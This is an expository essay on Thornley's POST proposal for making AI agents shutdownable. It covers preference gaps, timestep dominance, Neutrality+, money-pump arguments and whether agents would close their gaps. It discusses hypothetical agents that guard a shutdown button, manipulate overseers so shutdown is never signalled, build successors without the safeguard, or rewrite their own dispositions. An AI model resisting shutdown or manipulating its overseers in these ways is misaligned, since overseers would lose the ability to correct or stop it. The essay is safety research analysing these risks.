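# Would an AI agent with no preference about when it is shut down stay that way? Self-modification, successors and manipulation

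## What are preference gaps over trajectory length, and what would it mean to keep them?

The shutdown problem is how to design an artificial agent that people can switch off and that is still good at its job. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley breaks it into three requirements: the agent shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, it does not try to cause or prevent the button being pressed, and it otherwise pursues its goals competently. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) starts from much the same list. The requirements are hard to meet together because an agent can pursue almost any goal better if it is still running. An agent that cares only about paperclips, for example, will usually make more of them if nobody presses the button. That gives it a reason to hide what it is doing, persuade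 its overseers not to press the button, or copy itself to another server, even if nobody gave it a wish to survive.

Thornley proposes changing the agent's preferences about when it is shut down while leaving most of its goals alone. The agent has preferences between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time, which makes it useful, but none between outcomes in which it runs for different lengths of time. The argument is that such an agent has no reason to give anything up to run for longer. This doesn't settle whether the agent would stay that way. A capable agent may be able to rewrite its own dispositions, commit itself in advance or build other agents, and it does not obviously have a reason to protect its lack of preference. What would have to survive these changes depends on what the lack of preference consists in and how it keeps the agent from resisting shutdown.

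### Two ways to lack a preference

In this literature, "preference" refers to behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X over Y, and lacks a preference between them if it would choose stochastically, sometimes taking X and sometimes Y. This definition implies nothing about what the agent feels or judges, but it is enough here because people need a shutdownable agent to behave in a certain way.

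The agent chooses between trajectories or between lotteries. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, from the start until it receives the signal to shut down. Its length is the number of timesteps before that signal. A lottery is a probability distribution over trajectories. An agent that is unsure how its actions will turn out always chooses between lotteries.

Thornley distinguishes two ways of lacking a preference. The first is indifference, which ends when either option improves, however slightly. Someone offered two envelopes with three dollar bills in each will take either, but if one envelope gets a fourth bill, they will take that one every time. The second, which Thornley calls a preferential gap, or preference gap for short, can remain after one option improves. Someone may be unable to choose between a career as an accountant and a career as a clown at certain salaries, and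 an extra dollar a year for the clown will probably not change that.

Suppose an agent reliably picks Y+, an improved version of Y, over Y. The agent has a preference gap between X and Y if it chooses stochastically between X and Y, and also between X and Y+. For example, X could be the accountant's job, Y the clown's job, and Y+ the clown's job with the extra dollar. No single utility scale can represent these preferences. If X scored the same as Y and the same as Y+, then Y and Y+ would score the same as each other, and the agent would have no reason to pick Y+ reliably. An agent's preferences are incomplete if they contain any such gap and complete otherwise.

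### Why an agent with complete preferences cares when it shuts down

Suppose an agent's preferences are complete, meaning they have no gaps, and its job is to make money. To be useful, it must prefer a long trajectory on which it earns $2 to an equally long one on which it earns $1, prefer $3 to $2, and so on. Thornley proves that, for any shorter trajectory s, the agent can lack a preference between s and at most one of these long trajectories. In every other comparison with s, it cares when it shuts down. Suppose it lacks a preference between s and the long trajectory that earns $2. Since its preferences have no gaps, it must be indifferent between the two, and making either one even slightly better or worse would create a preference. So it prefers the $3 trajectory to s, and s to the $1 trajectory.

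In situations where the agent prefers a longer life, it has a reason to make early shutdown less likely, for instance by guarding the shutdown button. If it prefers a shorter life, it has a reason to get people to switch it off, perhaps by misbehaving on purpose. A designer could try to make the agent exactly indifferent between the two, but would have to achieve this separately in every situation the agent met.

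Researchers disagree about how much such results show about real dangers. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, examines a related theorem of Thornley's, which assumes that the agent cares about the results of meddling with the shutdown button but not about the meddling in itself. Thorstad's counterexample is his dog, which would rather eat something foul it has picked up on a walk than drop it, but prefers to drop it once told to. An AI agent's preferences could also change when it is asked to shut down. The request is evidence that carrying on may end badly, and an agent with some respect for people's wishes will not treat defying a request and honouring it as equivalent.

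The objection has force against anyone who takes the theorem alone to show that catastrophe is likely. It has less force against the proposal, because Thornley's working example is an agent whose training went wrong and which cares only about paperclips. Such an agent has no respect for people's wishes, so the proposal has to rely entirely on the agent's lack of preference about when it is shut down.

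### POST

Thornley's central condition is Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, and it has a gap between every two trajectories of different length. These gaps are far wider than the ones people have. An extra billion dollars would make a person prefer the clown, but under POST no improvement makes the agent prefer a life of one length to a life of another. Thornley argues that once one admits gaps at all, there is no evident reason for them to have a maximum size, in reply to the suspicion that gaps this wide are too strange to be possible. Training instils the gaps by giving the agent less reward for repeating a length it has already chosen. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extends this method to language models.

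A trajectory's length is the time until the shutdown signal arrives, which may not be when the agent stops working. "The signal never arrives" counts as one more length. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) imagines a rubbish-collecting robot that is certain the signal will come at timestep 5. If it crosses a busy road at once, it has an even chance of earning 1 at each of four timesteps or of being hit and earning nothing. If it waits one timestep for the road to clear, it earns 3 for certain. All these trajectories have the same length, so the robot compares expected earnings as usual, 2 for crossing at once and 3 for waiting, and waits. Defining length by the signal therefore matters for usefulness, because it lets a POST-agent lack a preference about when the signal arrives and still take care not to get run over.

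### From trajectories to lotteries

One objection to POST is that an agent with no preference between a short trajectory and a long one chooses between them at random, so it might in effect toss a coin over whether to resist shutdown. Thornley replies that an agent in the wider world never has to choose between a certainly short trajectory and a certainly long one. For example, resisting might give a 0.01 probability of shutdown at timestep 1 and a 0.99 probability of shutdown at timestep 2, while allowing shutdown might reverse those figures. Resisting and allowing are then same-length lotteries, meaning that they give positive probability to exactly the same set of lengths, however much the probabilities differ.

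This should hold everywhere because assigning any length a probability of zero creates two problems for an agent that learns by updating on evidence. No later evidence could raise that probability, and the agent would accept a bet in which it would lose everything if that length came about and gain nothing otherwise. Thornley concludes that a competent agent will never treat a length as possible given one action and impossible given another. The argument describes an ideal reasoner, and a trained network may not have exact probabilities at all. Still, the argument would fail only if the network treated some length as impossible, which would be a strong belief to hold about its own shutdown.

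Thornley shows that an agent satisfying POST would have circular preferences between lotteries if it always preferred the one that is better where their lengths match. Suppose option A earns $3 over one timestep for certain, while option B earns $2 over one timestep with probability 2/3 and $5 over two timesteps with probability 1/3. Such an agent would prefer A, because A is better where the lengths match and the agent has no preference in the remaining case. In the table, the three states of the world are equally likely, and each entry gives earnings and length.

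| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, length 1 | $3, length 1 | $3, length 1 |
| B | $2, length 1 | $2, length 1 | $5, length 2 |
| C | $1, length 1 | $4, length 2 | $4, length 2 |
| D | $3, length 2 | $3, length 2 | $3, length 2 |
| E | $5, length 1 | $2, length 2 | $2, length 2 |
| F | $4, length 1 | $4, length 1 | $1, length 2 |

Each option beats the one beneath it in two states and differs from it in length in the remaining state. F beats A in the same way. An agent that preferred A to B for this reason would have to prefer B to C, and so on down to F, and then F to A. So if its preferences contain no cycles or arbitrary exceptions, it has no preference between lotteries that share only some of their lengths. For lotteries with no length in common, Thornley assumes that an agent prefers one to the other only if it prefers some possible result of the first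 to some possible result of the second. POST rules that out. That leaves preferences between same-length lotteries, which are the only lotteries a competent agent will have to choose between.

### Timestep dominance and the cost of resisting

Suppose people want to switch off the paperclip agent. If it allows shutdown, then with probability 0.9 it makes 1 paperclip and shuts down, and with probability 0.1 it shuts down one timestep later, having made 3. If it resists, the effort keeps it from making the first paperclip, so with probability 0.1 it shuts down at the earlier time with no paperclips, and with probability 0.9 it shuts down one timestep later with 2.

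| | Allow | Resist |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips if shutdown comes early | 1 (probability 0.9) | 0 (probability 0.1) |
| Paperclips if shutdown comes late | 3 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) |
| Overall expectation | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips chooses Resist, even though Allow yields one more paperclip whether shutdown comes early or late. Resist has the higher expected total only because it makes late shutdown more likely, which leaves time to make more paperclips. A POST-agent does not prefer the longer trajectory to the shorter one.

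Thornley turned this pattern into a rule in 2024. When two lotteries leave the same trajectory lengths possible, one timestep-dominates the other if it is at least as good conditional on shutdown at each timestep, and better for at least one timestep. Under the Timestep Dominance Principle, the agent prefers the dominating lottery, so in the example it prefers Allow.

Thornley first called the whole scheme the Incomplete Preferences Proposal. A later edit of *The Shutdown Problem* calls it the POST-Agents Proposal and carries a notice that a newer piece has superseded the paper. In 2024, Thornley listed timestep dominance as a second principle to train into the agent alongside POST. In the 2025 paper, he calls nearly the same principle Neutrality and derives it from POST's consequence for lotteries and one assumption about competent agents.

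The assumption is that an agent will not give up anything to shift probability between outcomes it has no preference between. Thornley gives the example of an ice-cream shop that chooses each customer's free flavour by spinning a wheel. A customer with no preference among the flavours will not pay the server a dollar to bias the wheel. Training should also encourage this behaviour, since an agent that bribes a barista for the right-hand one of two identical coffees is wasting its user's money. A POST-agent has no preference between trajectories of different lengths, so under this assumption it will not give up anything to make one of them more likely.

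The conclusion that the agent never resists shutdown requires two more premises. The first is that the agent never chooses an option when it prefers another available one. The second is that for every way of resisting shutdown, there is a way of allowing it that leaves the same trajectory lengths possible, is at least as good at every length, and is better at some length.

Thornley thinks that resisting shutdown sets back an agent's goals in almost all situations. Time, energy and computing power used to guard a shutdown button cannot also be used to make paperclips, and people can add to the loss, for example by refusing to trade with agents they catch resisting. He allows for exceptions, such as a paperclip factory that stands on top of the button. Even a tiny loss is enough for the argument, because the agent sees no benefit in resisting that could outweigh it. But the loss has to matter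 to the agent. Using up electricity would not count if the agent had electricity to spare and no other use for it.

Dominance reasoning is often distrusted when the choice affects the odds. Thorstad compares the POST-agent to a tax dodger who argues that he will either go to jail or not, that in both cases he would be better off not having paid, and that he should therefore not pay. The tax dodger overlooks the fact that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley had anticipated the comparison, using a similar case about paying a shady character to protect one's car, and his reply seems right, though limited. The tax dodger would rather pay and stay free than keep the money and go to jail, so ignoring the odds works against what he wants. The POST-agent has no preference between the long life and the short one, so ignoring the odds doesn't work against anything it wants.

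An agent with these preference gaps can still serve its user badly. In one of Thornley's own examples, a money-making agent can work, which earns $1 with a 1 per cent risk of early shutdown, or steal, which earns $2 with a 99 per cent risk. If it is still running afterwards, it earns another $100 either way. The user's expected gain is $100 from working and $3 from stealing, but the agent steals because stealing earns a dollar more whether or not it is shut down early. Thorstad calls the lost performance a "safety tax" and points out that where a button gives the agent more time, the loss can grow without limit as the extra time becomes more lucrative.

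Thornley answered in 2024 that nobody can have the shutdownability without the recklessness. We can relabel stealing as "getting on with the job" and working as "spending effort to disable the button" without changing the payoffs or probabilities. An agent that looks only at those figures therefore cannot be both prudent in the theft case and shutdownable in the button case. But people can switch off an agent that steals, which it will allow, and retrain it to treat stealing as bad in itself.

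### Neutrality+

Timestep dominance does not settle many choices. Suppose the money-making agent can exploit, earning $1 now and nothing later, or invest, earning nothing now and $3 later if it is still running. Exploiting is better if shutdown comes early and investing is better if it comes late, so neither option dominates the other.

To settle such cases, Thornley derives a stronger rule, Neutrality+. For each option, the agent adds up the expected utility given each possible length, then chooses the option with the larger sum. In symbols, it chooses X over Y whenever Σ u_l(X_l) > Σ u_l(Y_l), where X_l is what X yields conditional on length l and the sum runs over the possible lengths. If a dollar counts the same at both lengths, Exploit scores 1 + 1 = 2 and Invest scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. Early shutdown has a probability of 0.01 in Thornley's version, but the sum doesn't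 include that probability, so the agent would still invest if it were 0.5. For the paperclip agent, Allow scores 1 + 3 = 4 and Resist scores 0 + 2 = 2.

Besides Neutrality, the derivation assumes that the agent acts as an ordinary expected-utility maximiser among lotteries of any single length, that its preferences are transitive, and that if it is indifferent between two things, swapping one for the other within a lottery doesn't change its preferences. The derivation also needs an exchange rate between utility at one length and utility at another. Designers would set this rate in training by teaching the agent to be indifferent between certain pairs of lotteries, and their choice can make the agent act as though some lengths were more likely than others. Cullen and colleagues therefore describe the agent as maximising expected utility while treating the probabilities of the lengths as fixed,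 though not necessarily equal.

Thornley compares the agent to a person who is certain that nothing they do can affect their chance of dying at any moment. Such a person would still save for next year but would spend nothing on living longer. The agent doesn't share that person's false belief, and can know that guarding the button would make shutdown less likely.

Neutrality+ also lets the agent accept a loss at one trajectory length for a larger gain at another, as it does when it invests. Timestep dominance leaves such trades undecided. Allowing them makes the agent useful, but it also means that a small loss at one length no longer always deters the agent from a scheme that would bring a large gain at another.

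### What would have to last

Neutrality+ changes the question of stability because it leaves the agent with complete preferences over the choices it faces in deployment. The rule compares any two lotteries that share the same finite set of possible lengths. The agent's preference gaps are between options that differ in which lengths they leave possible, and it faces those choices only in training. Thornley calls the role of the gaps "vital but indirect". Training instils them, and they later cause the agent to ignore how likely each length is.

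The agent must therefore keep disregarding those probabilities. Someone watching the deployed agent would see only that it never gave anything up for a longer life, and wouldn't see it choosing at random between living and dying. If it came to prefer the life with three paperclips to the life with one, and weighed that preference by probability in the usual way, it would switch from Allow to Resist, because Resist has an expected value of 1.8 and Allow has 1.2. A change would do no harm if it affected only choices the agent never faces and left its calculations the same.

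The agent could lose the disregard if each of its preference gaps became a preference or an indifference. This might happen through self-modification, gradual drift over a long run of choices, or reflection. Thornley himself raised this worry in 2024. An agent has an obvious reason to keep its preferences, because a future self with different ones would pursue different things, but it is much less clear that it has any reason to keep a lack of preference.

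An agent could also keep its gaps but commit its future self, or a machine it controls, to resisting shutdown if certain news arrives. Or it could build successors that do not share its disregard for when it is shut down. Thornley concedes that POST alone guarantees nothing about successors: if making new agents looked good enough at every trajectory length, a POST-agent would make them. An older and broader statement of the shutdown problem by Nate Soares and colleagues in 2015, which Thorstad discusses alongside Thornley's, requires the agent to preserve its programmers' ability to shut it down as the system evolves. Thornley's three requirements do not include this.

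Manipulation could prevent shutdown even if the agent's preferences stay the same and it creates no new agent to act for it. People decide when to send the shutdown signal, and an agent may influence them while pursuing its goals, or because doing so leaves it no worse off at any trajectory length. They would then never send the signal, and the agent would have satisfied POST throughout.

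## Does the risk of being exploited give the agent a reason to close its gaps?

An old argument in AI safety concludes that capable agents will end up with complete preferences, whatever preferences they start with. According to the argument, an agent with preference gaps can make a series of choices that leaves it with something worse, by its own standards, than it could have had. A capable agent will notice this and want to prevent it, so it will turn its gaps into preferences or indifferences before anyone can exploit them. Thornley cites versions by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2019). If the argument is sound, POST will not last in a capable agent.

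Writers on AI safety have often treated the opening claim as a theorem. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) checked the theorems they cite and found none that establishes it. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. It does not show that an agent that violates one of these axioms will lose anything. The Complete Class Theorem does concern avoidable losses, but it assumes complete preferences. Dutch book arguments show that an agent with incoherent degrees of belief will accept bets that are sure to lose, but they do not constrain what the agent prefers. Omohundro attempted his own derivation in 2007, but Thornley argues that he overlooked completeness and so assumed that preferences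 without cycles must rank every option.

That leaves money pumps, which are series of choices that lead an agent to something worse than it could have had. Money-pump arguments depend on assumptions about how the agent chooses, so they are not theorems. The most careful ones are in the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), which defends all four axioms. Thornley points out that the arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so the case for the four axioms depends heavily on the money pump for completeness.

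### A money pump against preference gaps

The simplest such pump uses three options. In option A, the paperclip agent shuts down early, having made two paperclips. In option A−, it also shuts down early but makes only one. In option B, it shuts down late, having made two. The agent prefers A to A−, and under POST it has a gap between B and each of the others.

The agent starts with A. Someone offers to swap A for B and, if the agent accepts, then offers to swap B for A−. The agent knows from the start that both offers are coming. It has no preference in either choice, so it might toss a fair coin each time. It then ends up with A half the time, B a quarter of the time and A− a quarter of the time. If it ends up with A−, it has one paperclip when it could have had two in a life of the same length. The loss could be far larger, because under POST the agent has no preference between B and A−,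 however bad A− is. For example, A could come with a million paperclips and A− with none.

Still, the agent's preferences don't force it into this. It could keep A, or swap A for B and stop there. Gustafsson calls such a pump "non-forcing" and thinks it would serve an exploiter poorly, since the exploiter might end up only swapping B for A.

The loss comes from making the second choice without regard to the first. To prevent it, Thornley suggests a policy under which the agent never chooses anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. An agent that has given up A for B will then refuse A− and keep B, which does not go against its preferences because it does not prefer A− to B. Thornley proves that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which offers are coming and that it can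 predict its own later choices. An agent without that knowledge or foresight may still lose out, but not necessarily because of its preferences.

### Closing the gaps by contract

John Wentworth and David Lorell take the case for completion further in their 2023 post *Why Not Subagents?*. They argue that an agent with gaps can do better by closing them, even by its original preferences. They took up the question after Thornley proposed incomplete preferences as an approach to the shutdown problem in an entry to the AI Alignment Awards contest.

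Wentworth and Lorell model an agent with gaps as a committee of subagents. Each has its own utility function and a veto, so the committee prefers one option to another only if every member does. Their example is the two of them choosing a pizza together, with these utilities:

| Topping | Wentworth | Lorell |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
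| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Wentworth and Lorell both like pepperoni more than mushroom, but their committee has a gap between anchovy and each of these. If the committee has mushroom and someone offers anchovy, Wentworth vetoes the swap. If it has anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, Lorell vetoes that swap. Before any offers arrive, the two could sign a contract giving up these vetoes. The committee would then rank sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese, with no gaps.

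Suppose that half the time they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, and half the time they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. With the vetoes in place, they keep the pizza they have, which is worth an average of 1.5 to Wentworth and 2 to Lorell. Under the contract, they still end up with anchovy half the time, but pepperoni replaces mushroom the other half, which raises the averages to 2 and 2.5.

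The contract can hurt one of them if the offers are lopsided. Suppose they have mushroom 20 per cent of the time and anchovy 80 per cent, with the same offers as before. Lorell then averages 2.2 under the contract, compared with 2.6 with the vetoes. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. If Lorell gives up his veto with a probability of a quarter, while Wentworth always gives up his, they again eat anchovy exactly as often as they did before. Wentworth's average rises from 1.2 to 1.4 and Lorell's from 2.6 to 2.8.

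Wentworth and Lorell argue that the same trick works whenever an agent has three options, prefers one to another, and has a gap between each of these and the third. If an agent that satisfies POST prefers one trajectory to another of the same length, those two form such a trio with any trajectory of a different length. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with such gaps have an incentive to complete their preferences by contract, precommitment or self-modification, and that only utility maximisers are stable. They offer this as an intuitive argument and list several weaknesses. For example, subagents with different beliefs might not find a contract that suits them both. The subagents are also oddly inconsistent, because they look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade.

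In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley built his reply on that inconsistency. The committee loses out because it follows what he calls a myopic veto rule, turning down any trade that leaves it worse off according to one of its utility functions, without considering what the trade might lead to. He proposed the Caprice Rule instead, modelled on a rule by the philosopher Brian Weatherson. The agent rules out a sequence of trades if another available sequence does at least as well on all its utility functions and better on at least one. It then picks arbitrarily among the sequences that remain. If it has mushroom and knows that it can swap it for anchovy and then swap anchovy for pepperoni, it will make at least the first swap. It therefore never ends up with mushroom when it could have had pepperoni, and it does this without closing any gaps.

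On Thornley's view, an agent with foresight can avoid missing out on the pepperoni. An agent that can't look ahead may still miss out, but it won't know that it has, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences.

Wentworth and Lorell had allowed for a third possibility, in which a designer or training process with foresight shapes an agent without it. Thornley accepts that training might make complete preferences hard to avoid, but the pressure would then come from the training, and designers who want the gaps can try to train for them. He also shows that completing a short-sighted agent's preferences may not help. Suppose the agent will choose between A and B. In half of all cases, choosing B would lead to an offer of an improved A, and in the other half, choosing A would lead to an offer of an improved B. If the agent chooses A with probability p, it misses an improvement with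 probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is. If choosing B leads to the improved offer in 60% of cases, always choosing B reduces the risk to 0.4. Reducing it further requires giving the agent foresight, and an agent with foresight can follow the Caprice Rule.

Wentworth answered that an agent can look ahead without knowing which trades it will get. When he and Lorell decide whether to swap mushroom for anchovy, they don't know if anyone will offer them pepperoni later. He suspected that rules like Caprice work well only in small decision trees, which implicitly rule out most trades. Thornley replied that the agent can include this uncertainty in its comparison. If there is an even chance of a later offer of pepperoni, and the agent would accept it with probability p, then taking anchovy now is a lottery that gives pepperoni with probability 0.5p and anchovy otherwise. The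 agent compares that lottery with mushroom and takes whichever it prefers. If it has no preference, neither choice is a mistake.

This reply seems to work for the pizza case. An agent that compares whole plans before any offer arrives will rule out refusing both swaps, because accepting both is better on both scales. When an offer arrives, the agent has no preference between accepting and refusing, so it can follow its plan without acting against its preferences. Following the plan is harder if it means acting against a preference the agent has by then, which is the situation precommitments are for.

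### Dynamic Strong Maximality

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen set out to show formally that an agent with gaps need not lose anything. He calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss, and opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences would let it. The agent that tossed two coins in the simple money pump is not opportunistic, though nothing forced it to lose.

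Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, has two parts. The agent first rules out every plan that it likes less than another plan still open to it, along with any plan exactly as good as one it has ruled out. From the rest, it may pick any plan that was not already worse than some other plan at an earlier stage. In the simple pump, the agent starts by ruling out the plan that ends in A−, because keeping A is better. After it swaps A for B, A is no longer available, and the first part would allow either B or A−. The second part excludes A−, because the plan that led there was worse than keeping A. The second part only chooses among plans that the first part allows, so the agent never has to choose something it likes less than another available option.

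The theorems cover finite decision trees and agents with precise probabilities. They don't require transitive preferences. They require only that no chain of preferences and indifferences leads back to its starting point if the chain contains at least one strict preference. Petersen considers three ways of choosing over time:

- An agent that looks ahead, picks a plan and reconsiders at every step will be opportunistic if it follows the rule and knows what each choice leads to. The same holds under uncertainty, as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it.
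- An agent that reasons backwards from its last choice to its first will also be opportunistic if it follows the rule, and here Petersen can drop the restriction on probabilities.
- A resolute agent chooses a plan at the outset and keeps to it. If the plan was not worse than another at the outset, the agent has nothing to regret. Petersen considers this so straightforward that he leaves out the formal proof.

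Some of the proofs assume that the agent's preferences stay the same as it moves through the tree. The theorems therefore show that an agent could keep its gaps without losing anything, but they cannot show that it would.

### Is it irrational to stick to the plan?

Gustafsson's second money pump, the Precaution Money Pump, does force a loss on an agent that chooses in the way he thinks rational. The agent again starts with A. A− is slightly worse than A, A−− is slightly worse than A−, and B− is slightly worse than B. The agent has a gap between each version of A and each version of B.

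| Offer | If the agent accepts | If it declines |
|---|---|---|
| First | It gets A− | It receives the second offer |
| Second | It gets A−− | It receives the third offer |
| Third | It gets B | It receives the fourth offer |
| Fourth | It gets B− | It keeps A |

Gustafsson works backwards from the fourth offer, where the agent has no preference between B− and A and so might take either. Declining the third offer could therefore leave it with B−, which is worse than B, and could not leave it with anything it prefers to B, so a cautious agent accepts B. Because it would accept B at the third offer, its choice at the second is effectively between A−− and B, and it might take either. Declining the first offer could therefore leave it with A−−, which is worse than A−, and could not leave it with anything it prefers to A−. So it accepts A−, although it could have kept A by declining every offer.

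The agent needs this caution only if it can't rely on its own later choices. Suppose it follows Dynamic Strong Maximality. If it reaches the fourth offer, it has already turned down B, so it refuses B− and keeps A. Since it can foresee this at the outset, it has no reason to settle for A−.

Gustafsson accepts that such a policy would block the pump if the agent were rationally required to follow it, but he doesn't think rationality requires this. When the fourth offer comes, B is no longer available. The agent's reason for avoiding B− was that it could have had B, but in his view only the options the agent can still reach should affect its choice.

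Gustafsson examines six versions of resolute choice and rejects them all. In one, the agent follows its plan even when it would prefer not to, which he considers plainly irrational. In another, the agent revises its preferences to fit the plan. He replies that if an agent has to abandon its preferences to avoid exploitation, those preferences still look irrational. The version closest to what Thornley and Petersen have in mind is the Conservative Approach, in which the agent follows its plan as long as it does not prefer to depart from it. This agent never acts against its preferences. Gustafsson objects that it would do nothing wrong by departing from the plan either, so rationality can't require it to continue.

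Thornley answers that this hardly matters to people who build agents. They need to know whether an agent can make a plan and keep to it, and it obviously can. If training can produce such an agent, money pumps give it no reason to complete its preferences.

The answer is a good one because Gustafsson is asking which preferences are rational, while the AI safety argument is a prediction about what agents will do. He counts a set of preferences as irrational if a money pump could exploit it in any possible situation, however unlikely. A philosophical objection to keeping plans doesn't show that an agent will stop keeping them. To support the prediction, one would have to show that agents are likely to meet money pumps and will respond by closing their gaps.

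On Thornley's answer, the stability of the gaps depends on another disposition that training must also produce. The agent must remember what it has turned down, or at least what it planned, and use this to choose when it has no preference. Ordinary training should encourage that, since an agent that throws away paperclips on a second coin toss will earn less reward. But rewarding an agent for avoiding waste might just as easily train it to always prefer A to B.

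### Trammelling

An agent that protects itself in this way may come to look like one without gaps, because over a long series of choices it might act as if it had closed more and more of them. Petersen calls this the trammelling concern. For example, after the agent has given up A for B, it reliably chooses B over A−, although it began with no preference between them. Judged by its behaviour, it now prefers B. A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's post raised the concern against the Caprice Rule, arguing that the agent in effect adds a preference every time it settles a choice in which it had none. Thornley agreed that the agent's preferences would move towards completeness, but said they would become complete only after it had faced a wide enough range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen.

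Petersen and Eric Chen argue that trammelling doesn't happen if the agent knows the structure of its decision tree, including any chance events. They distinguish the options that an agent's preferences permit from the one it happens to choose. They imagine a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, which are equally far away in different directions. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but hasn't learned that it prefers hay. In the same way, an agent that keeps B after turning down A is carrying out a plan it picked arbitrarily from several that its preferences permitted equally.

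In a comment on Petersen's article, Wentworth objected that this distinction doesn't help with shutdown. People who want to switch an agent off care about how it behaves, and they gain nothing from knowing that it might have picked a different plan. In Wentworth's view, the agent picks a plan at the first moment and then acts as if its preferences were complete, so Petersen's rule moves all the trammelling to the start. The agent might pick a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button, and then prevent its operators from pressing it.

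Petersen agrees that having several acceptable options is not enough to make an agent shutdownable. He thinks it is still useful because an agent that finds several outcomes equally acceptable has no reason to shift probability from one to another, which supports timestep dominance. The rest of Thornley's conditions then determine what the agent does about the button.

Wentworth's objection would be very serious for an agent that had only gaps and Petersen's rule, but it is much weaker against an agent that also satisfies timestep dominance. If guarding the button would make such an agent worse off at one trajectory length and no better off at any other, the agent prefers to leave the button alone. Plans that include guarding it are therefore never acceptable, so the agent can't arbitrarily pick one at the first moment.

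Some trammelling can occur when the agent meets possibilities it had never considered. Suppose it thinks its only choice is between A and B, and takes B. Someone then unexpectedly offers to swap B for A−, which is worse than A. To avoid ending up with something worse than it turned down, the agent has to keep B, even though it has a gap between B and A−. Petersen shows that this can't happen if the unexpected choices involve only outcomes the agent had already considered. He also proves a limit on how much trammelling there can be when new outcomes do appear.

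To state the limit, he sorts outcomes into classes, so that the agent can compare any two outcomes in the same class but no two in different classes. No matter how the decision tree grows, the agent's choice stays arbitrary among at least as many outcomes as there are classes, including the best outcome in each class. Under POST, all trajectories of a given length form one class. The agent might come to act as if it preferred a long life to a poor short one, but its choice between the best short life and the best long life would remain arbitrary.

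This is weaker than POST, which requires a gap between every two trajectories of different length. The proof also assumes that preference and comparability are both transitive and that the tree contains no chance events. A real agent would face many chance events and unexpected options. Petersen left that case for later work, though he suspects it would not change the main conclusions. He also cautions that his argument about known trees is conceptual and not a formal proof.

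Thornley's own answer doesn't depend on how much trammelling there is. He accepts that a resolute agent in a money pump will act as if it had closed some gaps. But closing a gap creates a preference where there was none, and doesn't reverse a preference the agent already has. The paperclip agent already prefers Allow to Resist, because Allow gives it one more paperclip whether shutdown comes early or late.

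Trammelling would threaten that preference only if the agent came to prefer one of the possible results of Resist to one of the possible results of Allow, such as a late shutdown with two paperclips to an early one with a single paperclip. It could acquire this preference through repeated choice only if it had to choose between exactly those two trajectories, and each option would then make one of the two lengths impossible. When it later chose between Allow and Resist, it would have to treat both lengths as possible under either option. Thornley argues that a competent agent would not go from treating a length as impossible to treating it as possible, because it never treats any trajectory length as impossible.

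Thornley used the same assumption to show that resisting and allowing shutdown are same-length lotteries. If a trained network did not satisfy it, both arguments would be weaker.

The agent does face bare choices between trajectories of different lengths in training, but trammelling seems unlikely to start there. Thornley's method keeps the agent from observing or remembering which lengths it chose before, so it can't act on what it has turned down.

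Neutrality+ makes trammelling less of a worry in deployment too. The rule leaves no gaps in the choices the agent faces there, so there are none for repeated choice to close or for a money pump to exploit. Pumps that exploit violations of the independence axiom are still possible.

The agent can therefore avoid exploitation without closing its gaps, but closing them would also work. In the simple money pump, an agent that adopted a fixed preference for A over B would be as safe as one that followed Petersen's rule. Wentworth noted that in all of Thornley's examples the agent is indifferent between keeping its gaps and completing its preferences. Thornley conceded in the same exchange that this indifference "remains an issue". Turning a gap into a preference does not commit the agent to anything it currently disprefers, so its current preferences give it no reason to object. To expect the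 gaps to last, we need some reason why closing them would be worse for the agent than keeping them.

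## Does timestep dominance make closing the gaps a losing move?

In 2024, Thornley conceded that an agent's usual reason for preserving its preferences does not seem to extend to its gaps. But he tentatively suggested that the disposition that stops the agent from resisting shutdown might also stop it from closing its gaps.

### Why agents protect their goals

*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013) gives the example of a chess-playing robot that would resist having its utility function changed to include checkers, because the change would lead it to play less chess.

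Omohundro also argued that such systems will be driven to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. This drive is compatible with the drive to protect their goals if they already have a utility function. But an agent with gaps would have to close them to represent its goals this way, and it is unclear whether its drive to protect its goals would prevent that.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows when an agent will protect its goals. In the paper's model, the agent chooses an action at each step and also chooses the policy or utility function it will use at the next step. It can make any modification at any time without penalty. Which modifications it makes depends on how it evaluates the future.

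A "hedonistic" agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have by then, so it adopts one that gives every outcome the top score. An "ignorant" agent judges the future by its current utility function but assumes it will keep acting as it does now. It is therefore indifferent to modifying itself and may damage itself by accident. A "realistic" agent also uses its current utility function but foresees how a modification would change its behaviour. Suppose a chess program finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. A realistic agent would not use the bug, because a future self satisfied with any position would win fewer games.

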